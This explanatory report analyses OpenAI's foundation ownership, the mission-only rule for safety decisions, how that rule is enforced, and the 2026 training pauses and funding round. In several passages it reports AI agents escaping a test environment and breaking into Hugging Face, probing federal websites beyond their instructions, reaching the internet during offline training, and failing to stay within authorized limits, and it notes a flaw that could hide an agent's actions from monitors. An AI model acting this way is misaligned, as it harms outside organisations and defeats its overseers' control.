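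Brian Mittendorf, who studies nonprofit accounting at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that people tend to focus on whether OpenAI's wealth serves a charitable objective. He thought it equally important that the product itself serve humanity. If the product does not, no plausible grant budget will make up for that.

According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, OpenAI's 2023 mission statement described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." The next version, in a tax form released in November 2025, dropped the word "safely" and made other changes. Benefiting humanity could still require safety, but the older wording made it much clearer that lost revenue was not a reason against delaying for safety.

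A defender of the argument can reply that grants also improve safety. If half of the $25 billion pledge goes to AI resilience, a $13.8 billion loss is larger than that whole budget. Mowshowitz doubts that such grants will decide whether AGI goes well. He considers the Foundation's control over safety more important than its share of the profits, provided that the control is real and the directors use it wisely. This seems right for a model that the company is about to release. The Foundation can order a halt directly without reducing that year's grant budget, while research grants may take years to reduce the same danger and may never do so.

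### How much of the loss is real?

The $13.8 billion is paper wealth, and dividends are unlikely to turn any of it into cash soon. CNA reported that OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. Even after the fall, the stake would be worth about $261 billion, more than ten times everything the Foundation has pledged. The Foundation would still have enough wealth to cover every grant it now plans, though it might not have the cash.

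If the price recovers, the Foundation loses money only on the shares it sells in the meantime. Suppose it has to sell shares that were worth $1 billion before a 5 percent dip. It receives $950 million, so the delay costs its beneficiaries $50 million rather than $13.8 billion.

The price also moves by more than 5 percent for reasons unrelated to any one release. In November, OpenAI settled for a valuation about 11 percent below its first target. NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* linked investors' change in mood partly to possible new obstacles to building data centers. Prospective investors in Anthropic, a rival developer, lowered the valuation they were considering from $1.5 trillion to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion. A board that rushed a release to protect the endowment from a 5 percent fall would be guarding against a smaller loss than market swings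 can cause within a few weeks.

These points don't fully answer the concern about a permanent loss. Once the company is listed, the Foundation could gradually sell its shares to fund grants, and a lasting 5 percent fall in their price would then cost future beneficiaries money.

### What if a rival takes the lost ground?

Competitors make a delay more expensive and may make it less useful. In its response to the petition, OpenAI said that without more capital it would have been overtaken by richer companies with no commitment to safe and beneficial AI. It also warned that AGI could be controlled by a few powerful people who are not focused on the public interest. OpenAI used this argument to justify raising money, but it also applies to a delay. This objection is more serious than the loss of grants because it concerns the mission itself.

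For the accident that kills a million people, with each death valued at $10 million, the threshold for a 5 percent loss is 0.13 percentage points. It rises to 1.1 points if a rival's model would cause 90 percent of the expected harm anyway, and to 3.3 points if the company also loses 15 percent of its value because its customers never return. Competition can thus restore much of the financial case against a delay. If a delay would put a more reckless developer in the lead, it could increase the total danger. The directors would then have a safety reason not to delay, even if the Foundation owned no shares.

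That case holds only if OpenAI is safer than whoever would overtake it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Rob Wiblin described the view that a board might accept more commercial freedom to keep a company with a strong safety committee at the frontier. He did not accept it, because he rated OpenAI's record on responsibility below Anthropic's and probably below Google's. Whitmer called the view reasonable if its assumptions hold, but he said the mission is to ensure that AGI is safe and benefits everyone, not to build it first.

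OpenAI has a standing promise to help a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI instead of competing with it, which supports him on this point. Keeping that promise would presumably cost shareholders far more than 5 percent.

### Would a larger stake have been better?

Some of the people most worried about commercial pressure on OpenAI also think the Foundation should have received more of the company's shares. Mowshowitz, who wanted the nonprofit to have over half of the company, estimates that it lost more than $250 billion in the recapitalization, and possibly more than $500 billion. He also quotes a watchdog group, the Midas Project, which called OpenAI perhaps one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history. Both criticisms rely on the old profit caps. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said that under those caps "all but a fraction" of the value would return to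 the world if the company succeeded.

The gap is large even without counting extreme success. If the Foundation had held 50 percent in October 2025, dilution in 2026 would have reduced its stake to about 42 percent. At November's valuation, that stake would be worth about $529 billion, about $254 billion more than the Foundation's actual stake.

This assumes that investors would have paid the same price for a company half owned by a charity. Axios' *OpenAI's chairman wrestles with the company's future* (2024) reports that Taylor said in December 2024 that he wanted more independence and resources for the nonprofit, while OpenAI still planned to make the company independent of it. According to the podcast, that plan would have given the nonprofit a stake of roughly 10 to 20 percent, so 26 percent was an improvement. The attorneys general also hired their own financial advisers to check that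 the deal was fair.

OpenAI told California that many investors had declined to take part in earlier rounds because of its unusual structure. Whitmer replied that the company had not seemed to have much trouble raising money, but he acknowledged that outsiders lack the information to settle the matter. Mowshowitz answers that OpenAI could have offered uncapped shares to new investors without removing the caps on old ones. This is a strong reply to the fundraising argument, but it is weaker when applied to investors who already had the right to turn their money into debt.

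More shares would also have made the Foundation more dependent on the company. With the larger stake, a 5 percent fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $26 billion instead of $13.8 billion. For an accident that kills a million people, at $10 million a death, the threshold would rise from 0.13 to 0.25 percentage points, because the Foundation would have more money at stake while the public harm stayed the same. The critics are right to want fair payment for what the nonprofit gave up, but payment in OpenAI shares strengthens the incentive they fear. Payment in cash or a mix of other investments would have avoided this, although a company that was losing money could hardly have paid $100 billion in cash.

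A larger stake does have one advantage for safety, because it makes the Foundation's directors harder to remove. According to Whitmer, shareholders can remove directors the Foundation appointed, up to a third of the board in any year, if two-thirds of the shares vote for it. When the Foundation held 26 percent, removing a director over its opposition would have taken about 90 percent of the other shares. At 22 percent, it takes about 85 percent. With more than a third of the shares, the Foundation alone could block any removal, including that of a director who had just voted for an expensive delay.

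## May directors weigh the Foundation's money when they decide about safety?

The company's directors are probably not allowed to weigh the Foundation's money when they decide a safety or security issue. The restructuring agreements require them to consider only the mission in those decisions, not the financial interests of stockholders. The Foundation is a stockholder, so the natural reading excludes the value of its stake. But the agreements don't define a safety issue, and a director could argue that grant money is part of the mission. An outsider would also find it very hard to prove what a director had considered.

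### The mission-only rule

In May 2025 Not For Private Gain warned the attorneys general that OpenAI's revised plan would not, by default, legally oblige the company to put the mission first. The agreements of October 2025 addressed this only for decisions on safety and security. Paragraph 8 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General's Office (2025) and the nearly identical paragraph 6 of the Delaware statement require the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, to oblige the board "to consider only the Mission" on these issues. Directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest."

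The rule binds the company's directors but doesn't mention employees, who make most decisions about how to test and supervise a model. It therefore affects their work only through the board's duty to oversee them.

It also covers everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role, even though the committee belongs to the Foundation and its chair, Zico Kolter, is not a director of the company. This is probably because of Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which both agreements cite and which allows a certificate of incorporation to give some of a board's powers and duties to other people. The committee has an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions, and it can halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.

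Neither agreement defines "safety and security issues." Releasing a model with a known dangerous ability clearly qualifies and pricing a ChatGPT subscription clearly doesn't, but a military contract or the division of computing power between safety research and new products is harder to classify. Not For Private Gain, in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), regretted that the rule doesn't explicitly extend to lobbying, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission.

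The agreements don't name anyone to decide whether an issue falls under the rule. The company's managers will often decide first, because they choose what to bring to the board or the committee. The committee's powers come from a Foundation board resolution of September 2024 and a contract between the Foundation and the company, and OpenAI has published neither. If California disagreed with how OpenAI had classified a decision, it could go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

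### Ordinary company decisions

The classification matters because directors may weigh money openly in other decisions. Under Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation, which for OpenAI Group is the mission. The Foundation's stake counts in this balance like any other stockholder's.

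If the directors are informed and have no personal interest in the outcome, a court will uphold their decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance competing interests, and while the company is private, those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares, worth $25 billion at November's valuation.

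Suppose the board must decide whether to launch a model in March or June. If the only doubt is whether the company has enough servers, the directors may consider how each date would affect the share price. But if the model has broken out of a test environment, they may consider only the mission.

Many decisions involve both kinds of problem. A director could try to split one, ignoring revenue when assessing the danger and counting it when choosing the release date. That would defeat the rule, because revenue could still determine whether the company releases a dangerous model. The more sensible reading of the rule excludes stockholders' interests from the whole decision until the directors have resolved the safety issue.

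### The duties of the charity's directors

Different clauses apply to the Foundation's own directors. The California memorandum recognizes that they owe fiduciary duties (legal duties to act for someone else's benefit) to the Foundation, the mission and the public. They must put the charity's interests before their own (the duty of loyalty) and act with care, which includes informing themselves before they decide. The beneficiaries are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

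None of these clauses bars the Foundation's directors from considering its money. A charity's board would normally fail in its duties if it ignored the charity's assets, and it may also have a duty to diversify them. For example, when the full Foundation board considers a merger of the company, it may ask how the deal would affect the endowment.

The mission-only rule names the company's board and the Safety and Security Committee but not the full Foundation board, which leaves a gap when the full Foundation board makes a decision that affects safety. Suppose the company's board overrides the committee, and the Foundation must decide whether to replace the directors responsible. A Foundation director might argue that the resulting turmoil would cost the charity billions of dollars and that the duty of care requires the Foundation's board to consider the loss. The duty to further the mission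 would still limit that argument, but the explicit ban on financial considerations might not apply.

The overlap between the two boards makes the problem worse. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026 as the second Foundation-only director that the agreements required. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards.

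The agreements require those nine to take annual training on the duties they owe in each role. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the two roles apart.

### Is grant money part of the mission?

A director who wanted to weigh lost grants could argue from the mission. The Foundation makes grants to benefit humanity, so losing them would set the mission back. Its stake also doesn't enrich any private owner. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* pointed out that the Foundation's founding articles contrast its purpose with "the private gain of any person." On this reading, the ban applies to the interests of investors such as Microsoft, but not to charitable money.

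Some of the documents support this view. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that a large shareholding would give the nonprofit resources for programmes that spread AI's benefits, "consistent with the Nonprofit's mission." The memorandum's opening recitals refer to the benefits that one of the world's largest nonprofits could bring to the state. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, sought both fair financial treatment for the nonprofit and protection for its safety mission.

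The opposing reading depends on the word "stockholders." The Foundation is one of the company's largest stockholders, and the clause makes no exception for it. The drafters could have made one by writing "other stockholders." They also added "or any other interest," which makes it hard to argue that a charity's financial interest is different. Under the same phrase, directors may not consider their personal investments either.

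Letting directors count grant money would also leave the ban with almost no effect. A decision that lowers the share price hurts the Foundation and Microsoft in the same proportion, so a director could consider every investor's interest by citing the Foundation's 22 percent stake. This reading would let financial interests dilute the safety mission, which Jennings wanted to prevent.

The argument for excluding the Foundation's money is much stronger than the argument for weighing it. The clause bans a specific consideration, and courts are usually reluctant to let a general term such as "the Mission" override a specific ban. But no court appears to have interpreted the clause, and a director who took the opposite view could find some support in OpenAI's own statements.

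Directors may still consider some financial facts under the ban. A delay that left the company unable to pay for safety research, or put a more reckless rival in the lead, would harm the mission even if the Foundation owned no shares. But the argument that a delay would leave the Foundation with less to give to charity depends entirely on its shares, so directors subject to the ban should leave it out of a safety decision.

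The Foundation's certificate of incorporation legally defines its mission. OpenAI dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its tax returns, but that does not change what the directors must consider. According to Fortune (2026), this was the last of six changes to the statement in nine filings. Jennings's office described the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI.

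A director who considers only the mission still need not always choose the most cautious option. Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that the safer future is one in which power is broadly distributed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who sincerely agrees could vote for an early release on safety grounds without thinking about money, but a director who cares mainly about money could give the same explanation.

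### Who can enforce the rule?

The attorneys general of Delaware and California are the main enforcers. Delaware's represents the Foundation's beneficiaries, and California's supervises charitable assets held in the state. The beneficiaries are members of the public, who generally cannot sue on a charity's behalf. The Foundation could sue as a stockholder if the company violated its certificate of incorporation, but it would be suing a board made up entirely of the Foundation's own directors.

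Under California's memorandum, members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice of a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the Foundation's Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review these transactions at the Foundation's expense.

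But the notice requirement doesn't cover individual safety decisions, so OpenAI doesn't have to notify California's attorney general before it releases a model or resumes a test after an accident. The attorney general will often learn of such a decision only afterward, and may then have to reconstruct the reasons for it.

In paragraph 8, OpenAI represents that the company's certificate contains the mission-only provision, but it doesn't separately promise that the directors will obey it. Directors who ignored the provision would violate the certificate and probably their own duties, but OpenAI could argue that it had kept its agreement with California because the provision was still in the certificate. The state could answer that the parties plainly intended the provision to govern real decisions. The memorandum is also harder to enforce directly against the company because the Foundation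 is the only OpenAI entity that is a party to it.

California has a stronger option under charity law. Its attorney general could accuse the Foundation's directors of breaching their duties to the mission if they knowingly left in place a company board that sacrificed safety for profit. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told the newsletter Obsolete that these duties somewhat reduce the problem of overlapping boards because they give the attorneys general a continuing way to intervene. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said in October 2025 that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom."

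Anyone suing over the rule would have to show what the directors considered, not just that they made a bad decision. The best evidence would be minutes, messages and the papers the committee received. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to require records made at the time of each important decision showing that the committee had considered only the mission. The California memorandum doesn't require such records.

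The public sees much less: when models come out, what OpenAI discloses about accidents, and testimony in court. The company must publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission, the first due by late October 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to use that report to explain how it defines safety and security, when the committee has stopped or delayed a release, and how directors handle their two sets of duties.

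### Has OpenAI followed it?

Not For Private Gain's view worsened over the first year. In November 2025 it still considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but it called the mission-only rule a critical requirement and the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal. It also worried that the warrant would make the committee favor speed over caution. In September 2026 it rated OpenAI's compliance with each commitment, including these:

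| Commitment | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | Several safety incidents |
| The committee has a contractual right of approval | Presumed compliant | The contract is not public |
| The committee can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter testified that it had formally requested two delays |
| The company gives the Foundation the resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No known staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
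| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Most have business ties to OpenAI or its market |

The first rating is based largely on an attack in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later.

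These facts are good evidence of poor safety decisions, but weak evidence that directors broke the mission-only rule. Employees may have misjudged the danger without considering the share price, and Not For Private Gain does not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. "Potentially noncompliant" is therefore a fair rating, and a firmer one would require internal records.

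At the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization," according to Not For Private Gain. He was answering a question about whether the Foundation employed safety researchers, so he may not have meant to describe all its duties. But a director who sees the Foundation mainly as a grantmaker is more likely to regard its endowment as part of the mission.

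OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the September assessment. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the Foundation and the company. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability." It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If that is true, regular meetings have not given even the attorney general a clear view of the company's safety decisions.

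The accusation about growth nearly describes a breach of the mission-only rule, but the complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not charity law. Those claims probably don't require the state to prove what any director considered. California could therefore win better safeguards without a ruling on whether directors may count grant money as part of the mission.

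OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He said OpenAI had published a detailed technical report and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. His published remarks do not address how the company's directors weigh safety against money.

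## What happened in 2026 when OpenAI slowed down while raising money?

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice between July and October 2026, and that autumn it tried to raise at least $30 billion. Investors put in less money, at a lower valuation, than the company had sought, but the reasons they gave had little to do with the pauses. These months are only a weak test of whether the Foundation's wealth discourages caution, because the pauses were short and the company's managers seem to have ordered them with no visible involvement from the Foundation.

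| Date in 2026 | Training and releases | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI delays its next model, GPT-6 Astra | |
| 18 August | It announces a two-week training pause and keeps its largest run on hold | |
| 28 August to 3 September | It restarts the largest run and releases Astra | |
| 12 to 16 September | | Altman rules out a listing in 2026; investors propose a valuation of $1.2 trillion |
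| 25 to 29 September | It pauses training again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | It seeks at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion |
| 1 to 8 October | Training resumes | Annualized revenue turns out to be about $50 billion, not $70 billion |
| 23 to 26 October | It says frontier models will train without internet access | The valuation under discussion falls to $1.25 trillion |
| 5 to 12 November | It launches GPT-6 Cyber | It raises between $11 billion and $15 billion |
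| 1 to 4 December | | Reports describe a $45 billion cash burn, trouble filling the round and revenue below target |

### The pauses

The first slowdown followed the July attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this training, a model attempts tasks and gradually learns to do what scores well.

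OpenAI's second reason to slow down was its Astra model. On 7 August the company said Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. According to Axios, this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks.

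The delay lasted less than a month. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level but judged its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not say how much they cost. Work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Monitoring may cost more in the long run, since OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

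The second pause came in September. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI made the decision hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. The direct cause was probably a separate incident, in which a model that was supposed to be training offline reached an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) both give that explanation.

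On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

Training resumed on 1 October, six days after OpenAI disclosed the pause. The company didn't announce the restart until 23 October, when it also said its frontier models would train without internet access for now. During the pause, it had used teams of AI agents to attack its training environments, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a connection. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other flaws in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

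On 5 November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra sold for security work and built around the hacking ability that had delayed Astra's release three months earlier. Deutscher reported that OpenAI's engineers had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser.

### The funding round and the listing

Investors began the autumn funding talks. According to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026), they proposed a valuation of $1.2 trillion in mid-September, while OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion. The proposal came four weeks after OpenAI had announced the first pause, so even if the pause worried investors, they were still willing to value the company about 40 percent higher than in March.

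By late September, OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A month later, it was discussing a valuation of $1.25 trillion, excluding the new money, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026). OpenAI also reduced the amount it was seeking to $15–20 billion.

Reports disagree about how much OpenAI has raised. It had secured the first $11 billion of the round by 6 November, from investors including Coatue and T. Rowe Price, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Six days later Interfax-Ukraine, citing CNBC, put the total at $15 billion. In December the Financial Times still put it at about $11 billion, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026). The higher figure may include money that investors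 had promised but not yet paid. By December OpenAI had extended the deadline, and one adviser described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors.

Delaying its stock exchange listing is the one financial decision that OpenAI itself attributed to safety. Altman said on 12 September that it was "an ill-advised moment to go public", and Gulf News' *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks* (2026) reported that he cited safety concerns. But the company also had business reasons to wait. In April, The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, didn't think the company would be ready in 2026 for the reporting required of public companies, though Altman wanted to go faster. OpenAI had also missed its first-quarter revenue target.

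TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* instead attributes the delay to Anthropic's stock market debut. The debut can't explain the original decision, because Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing about two months before Anthropic's shares began trading. It might still have affected the choice of a date in 2027.

Waiting to go public could delay some of OpenAI's funding. Of the $50 billion Amazon committed to the round that closed in March, $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at Astra's launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Nothing suggests that Amazon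 has accepted this and paid. A later IPO also means the Foundation must wait longer for a public market in which to sell its shares.

OpenAI can survive a pause of a few weeks without new money. It said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. CNA (2026) put its expected cash burn at $45 billion for 2026, so that sum would last nearly three years at the same rate if all of it were available to spend. But the burn forecast had been only $25 billion in April, and OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade. It cannot keep all of those commitments without raising or earning much more.

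### Was annualized revenue $50 billion or $70 billion?

In late September, news reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $70 billion. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that documents sent to investors showed close to $50 billion. The two figures probably measured different things, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the second pause reduced revenue by $20 billion.

A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher number counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus* reports that investors adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to compare it with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts sales of its models through cloud companies such as Amazon and OpenAI normally leaves such sales out.

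The quarterly accounts support the lower figure of $50 billion. OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter, up by roughly half from the second. If annualized revenue were $70 billion, September's revenue would be about $5.8 billion, leaving only about $2.1 billion each for July and August, slightly less than the second quarter's monthly average. At $50 billion, September's revenue would be about $4.2 billion and the earlier months' about $2.9 billion each, which fits better with a company that was growing all summer and released a popular model in September. This is a rough check, because OpenAI's measure combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage.

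The accounting explanation is incomplete. Asianet Newsable says an August estimate of $40 billion included the same adjustment, but revenue measured the same way could hardly have risen from $40 billion to $70 billion in a few weeks. OpenAI has not published a reconciliation. Landymore (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that investors had not forgotten the discrepancy.

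OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November. That was nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* calculates from these figures that the target was around $62 billion.

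### Did the pauses lower the valuation?

The $1.4 trillion valuation was OpenAI's asking price. Investors had proposed $1.2 trillion before the September pause and invested at $1.25 trillion in November, so the valuation they were willing to accept didn't fall. But demand was weak, and OpenAI raised at most half of the $30 billion it originally wanted.

Investors and reporters gave many reasons for this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI shifts value to US$1.25 trillion as funding talks finalise* linked the October cut to a fall in technology shares after mixed results from companies such as Meta, which revived worries about spending on AI. The revised revenue figure had come out earlier that month. Investors also complained to the Financial Times about OpenAI's cash burn and opaque finances. Anthropic's listing and the midterm elections, which raised fears of a regulatory crackdown, came in November.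 They help explain why the round was hard to fill, but they can explain the lower price only if investors expected them.

Anthropic's valuation also fell short of early expectations. Its November share pricing valued the company at $1.5 trillion, down from an expected $2 trillion, a larger proportional drop than OpenAI's. This suggests an industry-wide cause, although Anthropic's shares had risen 45 percent above the offer price by early December.

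None of these explanations includes the pauses. The closest link is the fear of regulation, which OpenAI's accidents may well have strengthened. If so, the accidents rather than the pauses cost OpenAI money, and slowing down may have limited the damage.

Restraint could also have hurt sales indirectly. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed the weak fourth quarter largely on GPT-6.2, which disappointed users. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites strong new models from Google and Amazon. GPT-6.1 Astra might have brought in customers in October if OpenAI had released it, and the September pause may have left less time to improve GPT-6.2. Both effects are plausible, but nobody quoted in these reports claims either.

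The pauses' expected effect on the valuation would also be almost impossible to detect. Delaying the whole business by two weeks would lower its value by about 0.4 percent, costing the Foundation roughly $1 billion, and the actual pauses delayed only part of the business. By comparison, the gap between the asking price and the final price was worth about $33 billion to the Foundation.

### Who decided to slow down?

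OpenAI's managers appear to have made the decisions about training. The company's posts of 18 August and 1 September describe each decision as something "we" did, and neither mentions the Foundation or its Safety and Security Committee. Under the process described in the August post, if the monitoring system flags a probable breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it's a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Altman announced the listing delay himself.

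The committee may have acted in private. It had already formally requested two delays, according to Kolter's testimony, and it may have demanded the August pause or accepted what managers proposed. OpenAI hasn't said which, or whether the company's board voted on any of these steps.

This limits what the episode reveals about the Foundation's incentive. It shows that a company controlled by a charity with almost all its wealth in the company's shares will accept short delays after a serious accident, but not that the charity's directors would insist on a delay against the managers' wishes. The public also sees only the pauses that took place, so outsiders wouldn't know if someone proposed a longer one in August and lost the argument because of the coming fundraising.

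### Why did it slow down?

Security best explains the two training pauses. Models had broken out of OpenAI's test environments, and OpenAI could expect more breakouts if it resumed the same work without repairs. It spent both pauses isolating systems and looking for flaws, then restarted once it considered its defenses adequate. A purely commercial company would probably have done much the same.

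Legal risk gave OpenAI another reason to slow down. Its agents had entered other organizations' systems without permission, and by late October it had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity. Continuing to train in an environment it knew to be insecure would have made a later lawsuit much harder to defend against. California didn't sue until November, so its suit can't have caused the pauses, but Condon reported that lawmakers were already pressing the laboratories to slow down. Legal risk explains the delay to Astra less well, because that model had no part in the Hugging Face attack.

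OpenAI also had its reputation to protect. It wanted to sell agents to businesses and shares to the public, and both groups would need to trust that it could control its models. Telling the White House about a delay and publishing long accounts of new safeguards helped protect that reputation, though OpenAI may also have had other reasons for doing so.

The mission is the hardest motive to test, because OpenAI would have cited it whatever its real motive. The mission-only rule required the directors to consider nothing else, but the same pause could satisfy the rule and protect the business. A delay that hurt the business badly and brought it little in return would be better evidence that the mission was the motive.

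OpenAI came closest to putting safety ahead of sales when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It gave up the release because of internal tests, not a public accident, in a quarter when it badly needed sales and was asking investors for $30 billion. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is also risky to sell to businesses, so a cautious commercial manager might have held it back too.

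## How do companies owned by foundations behave in general?

Companies owned by foundations earn about as much as other companies, borrow less and survive longer. Most of the evidence comes from Denmark, where foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest corporations. Some of these foundations have owned their companies for generations (Carlsberg's since 1882), so the evidence covers far more time than a few months at OpenAI. But researchers have mainly measured profit, survival and employment, which show very little about whether such an owner will give up profit to protect the public.

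### Why theory predicts poor results

In Denmark, an enterprise foundation is called an industrial foundation. A founder typically creates one late in life by irrevocably giving it a controlling stake in the company. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that the foundation's directors then face little outside pressure. They usually choose their own successors, and nobody can buy the company without their consent. The state regulator can remove them for gross violations, but not for poor profits. Their pay is fixed and averaged about $13,600 a year, a third of what directors of other listed companies received.

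Economists would expect foundation-owned companies to be wasteful, because nobody in charge gains personally from watching the managers closely. A foundation with all its money in one company also can't spread its risk, which should make capital more expensive, according to *The Performance of Danish Foundation Owned Companies*. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms* adds that the company may lack money to grow if it can't sell shares to the public. OpenAI has largely avoided this problem, because the Class N stock lets it sell ordinary shares without weakening the Foundation's control.

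### Are they less profitable?

The predicted weakness has been hard to find. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) found that, among the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992, those owned by foundations did slightly better than the rest. Hansmann and Thomsen compared these figures with those from two later studies, using return on equity, which is profit as a percentage of the shareholders' capital.

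| Period | Dispersed investors | Families | Foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1992 | 10.9% | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| 1995–2002 | 9.1% | 12.4% | 14.5% |
| 2003–2008 | 12.7% (all listed companies) | | 11.1% |

None of the differences within a row is statistically significant.

Managers have some freedom in how they report profits, so *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) also looked at share prices. It covered the 171 companies listed in Copenhagen throughout 1996–1999 and compared the 20 under majority foundation control with the other 151. The foundation-owned companies did not do significantly worse on any of four measures: shareholder return, risk-adjusted shareholder return, market value relative to assets, and profit relative to assets.

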